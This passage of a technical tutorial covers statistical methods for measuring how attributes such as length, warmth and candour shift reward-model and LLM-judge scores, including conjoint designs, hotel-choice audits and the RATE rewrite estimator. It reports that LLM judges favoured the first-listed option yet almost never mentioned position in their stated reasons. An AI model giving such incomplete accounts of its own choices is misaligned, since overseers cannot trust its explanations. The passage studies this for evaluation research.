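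Suppose a reply can't be both warm and candid in 60 words, so the researcher drops that combination. Two thirds of the remaining candid combinations are long, compared with half of the uncandid ones. A simple comparison of averages then values candour at 0.95 instead of the correct 0.9, because it attributes part of the effect of length to candour. Including length and warmth in the regression restores the correct figure here, but only because the attributes don't interact.

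### Crossing the levels

A full factorial design includes every combination of levels, which here is eight combinations. The last column of the table adds an interaction, explained below.

| Length | Warmth | Candour | Score | Score with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Cool | Uncandid | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long | Cool | Uncandid | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Short | Warm | Uncandid | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Long | Warm | Uncandid | 1.9 | 1.9 |
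| Short | Cool | Candid | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Long | Cool | Candid | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Short | Warm | Candid | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Long | Warm | Candid | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The reward model gives the same score, 1.9, to a long, warm reply that expresses false certainty and a short, cool, candid one. The experiment is meant to find this trade-off, in which a hundred extra words and some sympathy exactly make up for the false certainty.

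Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. A fractional factorial design uses only some of them, and researchers usually choose these with software that searches for the subset giving the most precise weights. *A Human-Centered Risk Evaluation of Biometric Systems Using Conjoint Analysis* (2024) cut 96 combinations to nine this way. Nine is the minimum needed to estimate a baseline and a separate weight for every level, so the design has no spare combinations for testing interactions.

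Leaving out combinations can also bias the weights. Suppose the researcher keeps only the four combinations in which one or all three of the attributes equal 1. With the scores in the last column, the estimated effects are 0.4 for length, 0.7 for candour and 0.1 for warmth. The warmth estimate is a third of its true value of 0.3, because in these four combinations warmth is high exactly when length and candour are both high or both low. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of warmth from the interaction between the other two. There is little reason to accept this problem to save a few responses when there are only three attributes, but with ten the researcher may have to leave out some combinations, and should choose a subset that keeps the most plausible interactions separate from the main effects.

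### Writing and checking the responses

The next step is to write several versions of the response for each combination and prompt. One version isn't enough to distinguish the effect of candour from the effect of the particular sentence used to express it. The position of the added material should vary too, with the sympathy sometimes at the start and sometimes at the end. Everything else, such as the medical facts, should stay the same.

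Length needs particular care. If the warm replies run 20 words longer than the cool ones, the reward model in the example adds 0.12 for the extra words, and warmth appears to be worth 0.42 instead of 0.30. Keeping the total length fixed avoids this but measures something different, as with the safety warnings discussed earlier.

The person or language model writing the responses won't always produce the intended level of an attribute. Someone who doesn't know the intended level should label each response, and a program should count the words. If 20% of the replies meant to be candid aren't, and 10% of those meant to be uncandid are candid, the share of candid replies differs by only 0.7 between the two groups, and an effect of 0.9 is measured as 0.63. Dividing by 0.7 corrects this if the failures are random. Discarding the failed replies can introduce a new bias, because short replies have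 less room for a caveat and will probably fail more often. Rewriting the failed replies instead keeps the design balanced.

### The average marginal component effect

Once the reward model has scored the responses, the researcher can estimate the effect of each attribute. The usual quantity is the average marginal component effect, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced for surveys. It is the average change in the outcome when one attribute changes level, taken over a stated distribution of the other attributes. For candour,

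$$\tau_C = \mathbb{E}_{(L,W)\sim\pi}\big[\bar r(L,W,1) - \bar r(L,W,0)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score for a combination, averaged over prompts and wordings, and $\pi$ is the distribution of length and warmth. If all eight combinations are equally common and there is no interaction, the candid replies average 2.35 and the uncandid ones 1.45, so the effect is 0.9. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, call averages like 2.35 and 1.45 marginal means.

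A least-squares regression of the scores on the attributes, with an intercept for each prompt, gives the same answer. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that if the researcher varies the attributes independently, the regression's coefficients equal the average marginal component effects even when the attributes interact.

In a conjoint survey, the outcome is usually whether the respondent picks a given option, so the effect is a change in the probability of being picked and depends on the competing options. The method assumes that earlier questions don't influence later answers and that the order of the options doesn't matter. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the effect doesn't depend on competing responses, and both assumptions hold automatically.

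### Interactions and the mix of responses

Now suppose that candour is worth less in long replies, perhaps because one admission of uncertainty has less influence among 160 words than among 60. An interaction term represents this:

$$r = 1.0 + 0.6L + 0.3W + 0.9C - 0.4LC$$

Candour adds 0.9 to the score of a short reply but only 0.5 to that of a long one. If a share $p$ of the replies are long, its average effect is $0.9 - 0.4p$, which is 0.70 when half are long and 0.58 when 80% are, even though the reward model is the same. Because the average effect depends on the distribution of responses as well as the reward model, a report should always state that distribution.

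The same term also changes the effect of length. An extra hundred words add 0.6 to the reward when a reply is not candid about its uncertainty, but only 0.2 when it is. Average effects don't show this difference, so a researcher who finds a sizeable interaction should report the separate effects and exchange rates. Here, one unit of candour offsets three units of warmth in short replies but only 1.7 in long ones.

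The probability given to each level can change the result of a conjoint experiment. de la Cuesta and colleagues found that 88% of the conjoint studies published in political science journals between 2014 and 2018 gave every level the same probability, which makes unrealistic combinations as common as realistic ones. They reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each compared ten pairs of fictional candidates. With uniform probabilities, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

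The best mix depends on the purpose. Equal shares are a reasonable default for describing a reward model, but predictions about training require the policy's own mix. If the policy becomes wordier, the average effect of candour in the example drops towards 0.5 even though the reward model hasn't changed.

With a full factorial, the researcher can change the mix afterwards just by reweighting the eight averages. For larger designs, De la Cuesta and colleagues describe a similar approach that fits all the two-way interactions and averages them over the target mix. This gives less precise estimates than using the target mix from the start. They also suggest drawing each attribute separately in its real-world proportions when nobody knows how often the attributes occur together. Drawing them separately assumes no interactions among three or more attributes.

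### Uncertainty and sample size

Repeating a question in a survey can be informative, but rescoring the same response with a scalar reward model adds no information. The average effects have no sampling error for the particular prompts and texts in the experiment. Uncertainty arises when the researcher generalizes to other prompts and other ways of writing the replies.

Suppose the effect of candour has a standard deviation of $s_p$ across prompts, and the scores of different texts for the same combination and prompt have a standard deviation of $s_t$. With $n$ prompts and $m$ texts for each of the eight combinations, the standard error of the average effect is

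$$\sqrt{\frac{s_p^2 + s_t^2/(2m)}{n}}$$

Taking $s_p$ as 0.6 and $s_t$ as 0.5, three ways of using 3,200 responses give quite different results.

| Prompts | Texts per combination | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.063 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.046 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.035 |

For a fixed number of texts, using more prompts is better than writing more texts per prompt. But with only one text per combination, the researcher can't measure how much the wording matters, so two may be a sensible compromise. If a single language model writes all the texts, they share its writing patterns, and adding more of them won't show how the reward model scores text from other writers.

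An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level if the standard error is no more than the effect divided by 2.8. In the example, with one text per combination, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 95 prompts and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 380. The text-to-text variation alone makes the standard error of the interaction between length and candour twice that of candour's average effect, so estimating the interaction with the same precision can take four times as many responses.

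Adding prompts until a result becomes significant makes false positives more likely. Molitor and colleagues simulated the same practice in surveys, where respondents correspond to prompts. No attribute had any effect, and they checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. A standard test at the 5% level found a false effect at some point in about 35% of the simulations.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts in advance. Molitor and colleagues instead convert the regression's usual test statistic into a running measure of evidence called an e-process. If there is no effect, it has at most about a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the researcher looks. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20, or when the accompanying confidence interval, which is wider than an ordinary one, is narrow enough. In their simulations, stopping early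 often saved more than a quarter of the planned sample. The guarantee requires the prompts to arrive in random order, so it doesn't hold if the researcher scores all the medical questions before the coding ones.

### Showing that an attribute has no effect

A developer who wants to show that a reward model ignores warmth can't rely on a non-significant result, since a small experiment can produce one even when the effect is large. The developer should instead decide in advance what range of effects counts as negligible, then run an equivalence test. This uses two one-sided tests to check that the effect lies above the range's lower limit and below its upper limit.

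Showing that an effect is negligible can take more data than detecting one. If we count average effects within ±0.05 as negligible and warmth's true average effect is zero, we need about 1,660 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that its effect is negligible. This assumes the same variation as before and one text per combination.

Warmth may affect scores even if its average effect is convincingly zero. For example, it might add 0.3 when the user is in mourning and subtract 0.3 when the user is debugging code. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* uses a conditional randomization test to check whether an attribute has any influence, without assuming what form it takes. To test warmth, the researcher would repeatedly shuffle the labels "warm" and "cool" among responses that share a prompt, length and level of candour, and each time fit a flexible model that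 can include interactions. If the real labels help to predict the scores much more than the shuffled ones do, warmth affects at least some of the scores.

### Intervals for exchange rates

Dividing the candour effect of 0.9 by the warmth effect of 0.3 gives an exchange rate of 3. The researcher can find a confidence interval for this rate with Fieller's method, which tests, for each possible rate $k$, whether the candour effect minus $k$ times the warmth effect differs significantly from zero. The interval contains the values of $k$ for which it does not.

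Suppose the standard errors are 0.05 for candour and 0.04 for warmth, and the two estimates are uncorrelated. The interval then runs from 2.3 to 4.1. If the warmth estimate were 0.05 instead of 0.3, every rate above about 7 and every rate below about −32 would be compatible with the data. This is because warmth could have a very small positive value, which would make candour worth a huge amount of warmth, or a small negative value. No finite interval can accurately describe this set of rates.

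A common alternative, the Krinsky–Robb method, draws thousands of pairs of effects from their estimated joint distribution, divides one effect by the other in each pair, and uses the middle 95% of the ratios as the interval. It works well when the denominator is clearly different from zero. Otherwise it still produces a finite interval, which can look more informative than it is.

### The hotel-choice audit

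*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) is the most complete recent template for such an experiment, though it tested no scalar reward models. On each trial, one of twelve LLMs, prompted to act as a travel assistant, read a traveller's request and five invented hotel descriptions, then recommended one hotel.

The hotel descriptions had seven attributes with two or three levels each, giving 432 combinations. Baig and colleagues drew every level at random and put the hotels in random order. All of the hotels had four stars and were near the city centre. The main experiment had 3,024 trials per LLM, divided equally among three types of traveller and nine wordings of the request. Before collecting the data, the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis, and used simulations to find the smallest effects they could reliably detect. These were about 1.8 to 2.9 percentage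 points for single attributes and list position, and 5.4 for the interaction between rating and number of reviews.

The table shows the average effects across all twelve LLMs. The price equivalent is the change in the nightly rate that would offset each effect.

| Change | Effect on chance of recommendation | Price equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points | $126 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points | – |
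| Eco-certification | +11.6 points | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points | $33 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 points | $6 |
| Hotel chain instead of independent | −1.8 points | −$7 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 points | $0.50 |

Baig and colleagues calculated price equivalents only after confirming that a higher price always lowered the chance of a recommendation. Anyone using length as the common unit for a reward model should similarly check that the score always rises or always falls with length. If it rises between 60 and 160 words but falls between 160 and 400, the effects of other attributes can't be converted into words at a single rate.

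The price equivalents also assume that every dollar has the same effect, which isn't true here. A hotel loses 21.4 points when its price rises from $129 to $189, but only 8.7 more when it rises to $249. Eco-certification offsets about half the effect of the first $60 increase and more than offsets the second, so its price equivalent of $46 is an average that fits neither increase well.

The result for management responses illustrates an equivalence test. The researchers had decided that effects smaller than 1.5 points were negligible, and the 95% interval of −0.5 to 0.7 falls entirely within that range. The effect of a recent review is clearly different from zero, but its interval of 0.9 to 2.2 includes values on both sides of 1.5, so it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

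Averages over LLMs and travellers hide large differences. Being first on the list was worth about $12 a night on average, but Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for roughly three quarters of that. It favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, while position had little effect on most of the other LLMs. The effect of eco-certification ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points across LLMs. Baig and colleagues conclude that LLMs give this attribute more weight than people do, but a third of their prompts came from a couple who said that sustainability mattered to them. Certification was worth $65 for this couple, compared with $37 for a family on a budget and $39 for a business traveller, so a mix with fewer such couples would have given a lower average.

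The researchers also checked for effects that shouldn't exist. They assigned 40 neutral hotel names at random and found that the names had a small but statistically significant effect on choices. Because the assignment was random, this doesn't bias the other effects. For a reward model, the equivalent check is to vary a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a person in an example.

The reporting is weaker in other respects. The paper counts ten of its twelve hypotheses as supported, but one of those ten predicted that belonging to a chain would help a hotel, and it hurt. The statistical test used for this hypothesis detects effects in either direction. The paper also promises a public archive, but its data statement offers the code and data only on request. Two of the three researchers work for a company in the travel industry that also provided the computing resources.

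### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) focused on exchange rates. They described hotel rooms by seven attributes, which gave 480 possible combinations. They randomly split these into 240 pairs and asked LLMs to choose one room from each pair. They then fitted a logistic choice model and used the weight on price to convert the other weights into money.

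They also repeated the experiment with the two rooms swapped. The table gives the resulting values in Hong Kong dollars for both orders, along with estimates from a 2015 study of human guests. The rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 dollars a night.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
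| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

The exchange rates are much easier to compare than the weights behind them. Gemini's weight on club access was five times Llama's, but its willingness to pay for access was less than half of Llama's, because its weight on price exceeded Llama's by an even larger factor. The overall scale of a choice model's weights also reflects how consistently the chooser behaves.

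Some of the values depended heavily on how the researchers described an attribute. When Reusens and colleagues removed the prompt's explanation that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by about half for all three LLMs. When they added a description of famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view, its value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. They interpret this as sensitivity to positive framing. That may be partly right, but the longer descriptions also mention more benefits, and a club with free breakfast is worth more than one that might not have it. A conjoint experiment on a reward model has the same ambiguity whenever the responses at one level of an attribute contain more words or more detail than those at another.

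Other prompts made the exchange rates meaningless. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, the value of club access implied by Gemini's choices rose to $92,562, presumably because price hardly affected those choices and the ratio's denominator was therefore near zero. After the researchers added three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the weight on price became positive, as if Gemini preferred higher prices. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the researchers could not estimate a trade-off. A researcher should therefore check the weight in the denominator separately for each kind of prompt.

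### Order effects in LLM judges

The order of responses can bias an LLM judge that compares them, so a conjoint experiment has to account for it. The researcher can randomize the order, as Baig and colleagues did, or present every pair both ways, as Reusens and colleagues did. In either case, a position term in the regression expresses the bias in the same units as the other effects. In the hotel-room study, going by the published weights, being option A was worth roughly 660 to 960 Hong Kong dollars to Llama, more than a harbour view, and 100 to 150 to Gemini.

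Balancing the order of the options removes position bias from the average effects, but it can't recover preferences that the bias has overridden. Reusens and colleagues tested several smaller LLMs but excluded them because they often chose the first option whatever it contained, so their choices held almost no information about the attributes.

Unlike a scalar reward model, an LLM judge can give different answers to the same question, but repeating the question often adds very little information. Baig and colleagues presented 108 sets of hotels five times each to eleven of their LLMs at an ordinary temperature setting. Eight gave the same answer every time, while the three smallest gave their most common answer in 81% to 93% of cases. For most of these judges, testing new prompts and texts would therefore be more useful than repeating calls.

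The effect of order has to be measured, because an LLM judge may not mention it when asked to explain its choices. Baig and colleagues found that LLMs' stated reasons broadly agreed with the measured effects, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But none of the LLMs, not even the one that favoured the first hotel by 26 points, mentioned a hotel's position on the list in more than 0.7% of its explanations.

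## Rewriting a response to change one attribute

In a factorial experiment, a reward model scores responses that a researcher designed, which may not resemble what chatbots write. Researchers can instead start from real responses and have a language model rewrite each one to change a single attribute, such as by making it warmer. The reward model then scores both versions.

A language model asked to make a response warmer usually changes other things too. It may correct the spelling, tidy the formatting or cut a rambling sentence, and those changes may raise the reward model's score as much as the added warmth does. Telling the rewriter to change nothing else doesn't reliably prevent this. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. They therefore have the model rewrite its own rewrite to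 restore the original attribute, and then compare the two rewrites.

### Three estimators

Label each response $y_i$ with $w_i = 1$ if it has the attribute and $w_i = 0$ if it doesn't. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of a response that differ only in the attribute. A dataset contains only one of the two, so the researcher has to estimate the score of the other.

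The naive estimator avoids rewriting altogether. It takes the average score of the $n_1$ responses that have the attribute and subtracts the average score of the $n_0$ responses that lack it:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i, y_i)$$

This has all the confounding problems of a regression without controls, and it also mixes prompts.

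Now let $y_i'$ be a rewrite of $y_i$ with the attribute reversed, and $y_i''$ a rewrite of $y_i'$ that reverses it again. The single-rewrite estimator averages the differences between originals and rewrites:

$$\tilde\delta_i = \begin{cases} r(x_i, y_i) - r(x_i, y_i') & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The double-rewrite estimator, which Reber and colleagues call RATE, puts the second rewrite in place of the original:

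$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} r(x_i, y_i'') - r(x_i, y_i') & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i'') & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The version with the attribute always comes first in the subtraction, and the original's score no longer appears.

Averaging $\delta_i$ over all responses estimates the ATE. Averaging only over responses that originally had the attribute estimates the effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging over those that lacked it estimates the effect on the untreated (ATU). These can differ a lot. In the earlier conjoint example with an interaction, candour added 0.9 to a short reply and 0.5 to a long one. If 80% of the candid replies in a dataset are long but only 20% of the uncandid ones are, the ATT is 0.58 and the ATU is 0.82. A developer who wants to know what a policy would gain by adding candour to replies that lack it needs the ATU.

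### Cancelling a typo correction

Suppose warmth adds 0.3 to the score, every original contains typos, and the rewriter always fixes them, which adds 0.5. The first rewrite leaves no typos for the second to fix, so both rewrites score 0.5 higher than they would with typos.

| Original | Score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
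| Cool | 1.0 | 1.8 (warm) | 1.5 (cool) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Warm | 1.3 | 1.5 (cool) | 1.8 (warm) | −0.2 | 0.3 |

When the original reply is cool, the single rewrite makes warmth look almost three times as valuable as it is, and when the original is warm, it makes warmth look harmful. If the dataset has equal numbers of cool and warm replies, the two errors cancel and the average is the correct value, 0.3. The average is 0.6 if 80% of the originals are cool and zero if 20% are. The double rewrite gives 0.3 in all three cases.

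Using equal numbers of warm and cool originals doesn't help if typos are more common in one group. Suppose only the warm originals have typos, so the cool ones score 1.5 before rewriting. The naive estimate is then −0.2, and the single-rewrite estimate averages 0.05. The double-rewrite estimate is still 0.3.

### The two assumptions

To prove that the double rewrite works, Reber and colleagues divide a response into the attribute $w$, the properties $z$ that rewriting never affects, such as the topic, and the properties $\xi$ that it might affect, such as grammar. They then make two assumptions:

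1. The off-target changes come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter is as likely to fix a typo when it makes a reply warmer as when it makes one cooler.
2. The score is a sum, $r = f(x, w, z) + g(x, \xi)$, so the off-target changes don't interact with the attribute. Fixing a typo adds as much to a warm reply as to a cool one.

For a response that had the attribute, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

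$$f(x,1,z) + \mathbb{E}[g(x,\xi'')] - f(x,0,z) - \mathbb{E}[g(x,\xi')] = f(x,1,z) - f(x,0,z)$$

The two expectations cancel because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, leaving the effect of the attribute. If scores are also bounded and the responses are a random sample, the estimates are unbiased and their error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Reber and colleagues describe the assumptions as only sufficient, and say the theorem is meant to show that imperfect rewrites give the right answer under some conditions.

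### Tests with a known answer

The researchers tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, because they could be fairly sure that this doesn't affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored everything with an open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. One misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with "It" again and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers misspelled more words, while RATE's double-rewrite estimates stayed close to zero.

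This test is favourable because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions, as the first assumption requires. Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be near zero. The researchers selected reviews so that the proportion of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%. As it rose, the naive estimate also rose, the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and RATE's estimate didn't change. However, a sentiment classifier's score should depend little on how informative a review is, so this test wouldn't detect errors caused by rewrites that add or remove information.

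### Length in three reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to FsfairX, ArmoRM and NCSOFT's OffsetBias model, all among the top performers on RewardBench at the time. They estimated how length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment affect reward, using responses from several datasets, including film reviews, chatbot replies and ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' explanations. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They conclude that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. NCSOFT designed its model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may penalize complexity.

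For eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, the paper lists ArmoRM's scores for the original and both rewrites, which mostly lie between 0.08 and 0.17. Between the original and the first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. Between the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in only five cases, and the average difference is 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to estimate an effect, but for the same answers, ArmoRM appears to have a consistent length bias under the first comparison and almost none under the second.

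There are two possible reasons. The short originals were often untidy (one starts without a capital letter), and after two rewrites they were short again but scored 0.025 higher on average. RATE removes that kind of difference by design. But GPT-4o may also have added information when it lengthened these answers and kept some of it when it shortened them again, and the method doesn't account for that.

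The naive estimator is also a fairly weak baseline. The paper doesn't include a within-prompt regression with controls for accuracy and formatting, which would probably have removed some of the apparent length effect too.

### When the errors don't cancel

A double-rewrite estimate is the change in score during the second rewrite, with the sign reversed if that rewrite removes the attribute. The first rewrite only prepares the text, for instance by fixing typos. For length, the estimate therefore measures the effect of cutting a text if the original was short, and of expanding one if the original was long.

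Cutting and expanding a reply change its content by different amounts. Suppose a hundred extra words alone raise the reward by 0.2, but the rewriter also removes facts worth 0.3 when it cuts a reply and adds facts worth only 0.1 when it expands one. RATE then gives a length effect of 0.5 for originally short replies and 0.3 for originally long ones, while the effect the researcher wanted to measure is 0.2.

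A second rewrite can't always restore information that the first one removed. In one of the paper's helpfulness examples, ArmoRM gave a score of 0.164 to a summary of a conversation about treatments for anxiety. GPT-4o made the summary unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o asked for more details, and this reply scored 0.040. The double rewrite therefore implies that helpfulness slightly lowers the score, while the single rewrite implies a gain of 0.117 and is clearly the better measurement here. Value attributes can have the same problem. If a rewriter removes the candour from the rice reply, it may also remove the mention of the toxin, and a second rewrite could restore the blunt tone without restoring that fact.

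Repeated rewriting may cause errors of its own. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when language models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row, each version tends to resemble the one two steps earlier. Changing an attribute is a different task, but a similar cycle would give first and second rewrites different styles. If a reward model scored the second style 0.1 higher, RATE would overstate the effect by 0.1 for responses that had the attribute and understate it by 0.1 for those that lacked it. These errors would cancel out in the average only if the two groups were the same size.

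The second assumption fails if tidying a text changes how much the attribute affects the reward. If warmth adds 0.6 to the reward of an untidy reply but 0.3 to that of a tidy one, RATE will give 0.3, because both texts it compares are tidy. This isn't the effect of warmth on the rewards of the responses in the dataset, but it may be more useful for predicting training, since a policy's replies are probably closer to GPT-4o's prose than to a Reddit comment.

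Rewriting also fails if the attribute doesn't apply to the text. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also often answered questions instead of rewriting them, until the researchers added an instruction not to. It helps to read a sample of rewrites before scoring thousands of them, and to have a different model label whether the attribute changed.

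### Other ways to cancel the rewriter's habits

A researcher can also make both versions directly from the original. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of language models that review scientific papers, describes this design. Each rewriting model produced two versions of a paper for each of six rhetorical attributes, one for each direction of change, giving 2,880 rewritten manuscripts. Because both versions are first rewrites, comparing them cancels out corrections that the rewriter always makes and avoids any difference in style between first and second rewrites.

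Another control is a placebo edit. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) measured how much a system that looks up documents benefits from having the correct answer in the text it reads. It masked the answer, separately masked some other words, and subtracted the second effect from the first. For a reward model, the placebo could be a rewrite that leaves warmth unchanged. In the typo example, the placebo raises a cool reply's score from 1.0 to 1.5, while the warm rewrite raises it to 1.8. Subtracting the placebo's gain of 0.5 from the warm rewrite's gain of 0.8 gives 0.3, the correct effect of warmth.

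Neither control ensures that the content stays the same. If lengthening a response adds facts and shortening it removes them, the longer and shorter versions will still differ in facts.

### What "longer, with nothing else changed" can mean

Length is an awkward attribute to isolate because a text can't become longer without containing more words, and the words have to say something. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, make the difficulty precise. They define the isolated effect of an attribute as its average effect when the rest of the text, $a^c$, has the same distribution with and without the attribute. The definition requires overlap:

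$$0 < P\big(a = 1 \mid a^c\big) < 1$$

To isolate the effect of an attribute, it must be possible for the attribute to take either value while the rest of the text stays fixed. If "the rest" includes every word, it determines the length, so the separate effect of length is undefined. The researcher therefore has to choose what to hold fixed, such as the facts and the tone, and let the wording vary.

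Different ways of lengthening a response can have opposite effects on how it is judged. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as an LLM judge, with its own ordinary responses as the baseline. Pasting the same response three times made it lose more often than it won, and so did padding it with broad, unrelated details. Asking for a comprehensive answer made it win more often. But repetition raised scores in *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Duplicating steps or making their wording more verbose consistently increased the scores.

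Another option is to hold only the most important property constant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test in which a language model makes correct answers to school mathematics questions more verbose, averaging 477 words, while keeping them correct. Under the paper's standard, a reward model may take length into account, but verbosity alone shouldn't lead it to prefer an incorrect answer.

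Isolating an attribute isn't always the right goal. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. Because the effect of optimism alone may be hard to interpret, the paper estimates the natural effect, which includes the attributes that usually accompany it. As with the safety warnings discussed earlier, a developer checking for padding needs the isolated effect of length, while one predicting how long a policy's answers will become needs the natural effect.

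The instruction in the RATE experiments was to make the answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else", which encourages padding. In one example, an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching grew from about 70 words to nearly 120, mostly by restating its own points. A second rewrite cut it to about 55. ArmoRM scored the original 0.113, the longer version 0.127 and the final version 0.138. Comparing the longer version with the original suggests that length helps, while comparing it with the final version suggests that length hurts, though the final version is also more tightly written than the original. If most of the rewrites were like this one, the small length effects show that padding does little to raise these reward models' scores. The information that longer answers usually contain may still raise them a lot.

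The word counts also matter for exchange rates because "longer" isn't a fixed amount. Here the first rewrite added 46 words and the second removed 61. To get a weight per word, the researcher should regress the difference in score between the two rewrites on their difference in length.

### Testing proposed explanations of a score

RATE can only measure attributes that a researcher has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a language model to propose attributes. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses that a reward model has scored, then suggests specific behaviours that might account for the difference in score, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." A second language model tests each suggestion by rewriting both responses. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes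 it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. A suggestion passes if both scores move in the expected direction.

The researchers first trained the explainer on 4,825 examples labelled by GPT-4o. The explainer then generated several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs, and the researchers trained it to prefer explanations that passed the test over ones that didn't. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs for each of three scalar reward models, with three explanations per pair. The ranges in the table cover three sizes of explainer.

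| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| RewardExplainer, initial training only | 31.8–33.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 35.9–39.9% |
| RewardExplainer, after feedback | 44.4–48.4% | 38.0–41.4% | 42.9–45.3% |

Feedback from the reward model helps, but more than half of the final explanations still fail. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall at random, about 25% would pass.

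The test compares rewrites with originals, so it has the same weakness as a single rewrite. In the typo example, adding warmth to the cool reply raises the score by 0.8, but removing it from the warm reply also raises the score, by 0.2, so a true explanation fails the test. He et al. reduce this risk by identifying the exact phrases to edit and instructing the rewriter not to fix mistakes or generally improve the response. Additions still succeeded more often than removals for eight of the nine trained explainers. This could be because editing slightly improves responses in general, although removing a behaviour may also be harder than adding one. In a check on 50 pairs, two language models, one of which had written the edits, rated how well the edits changed only what they should. Both gave the phrase-guided edits an average above 9 out of 10.

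Passing the test doesn't prove that the explanation is right either. One prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the proposed behaviour was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response contained the confused claim that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly". Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but this also gave the response a correct answer. Removing the direct opening from the better response, which still said later that cattle can't fly, lowered its score by only 1.3, which is probably closer to the value of directness.

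The method can still find trade-offs a researcher might not look for. In an algebra example, RM-Mistral-7B scored a step-by-step solution 4.8 and a bare answer 2.4, although both were wrong. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its score by 3.6. The test checks only the direction of a change, so an effect of 0.01 passes as easily as one of 3.6. Explanations that pass are best treated as candidates until their effects are measured with double rewrites or a placebo control.

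### Choosing between rewriting and a factorial design

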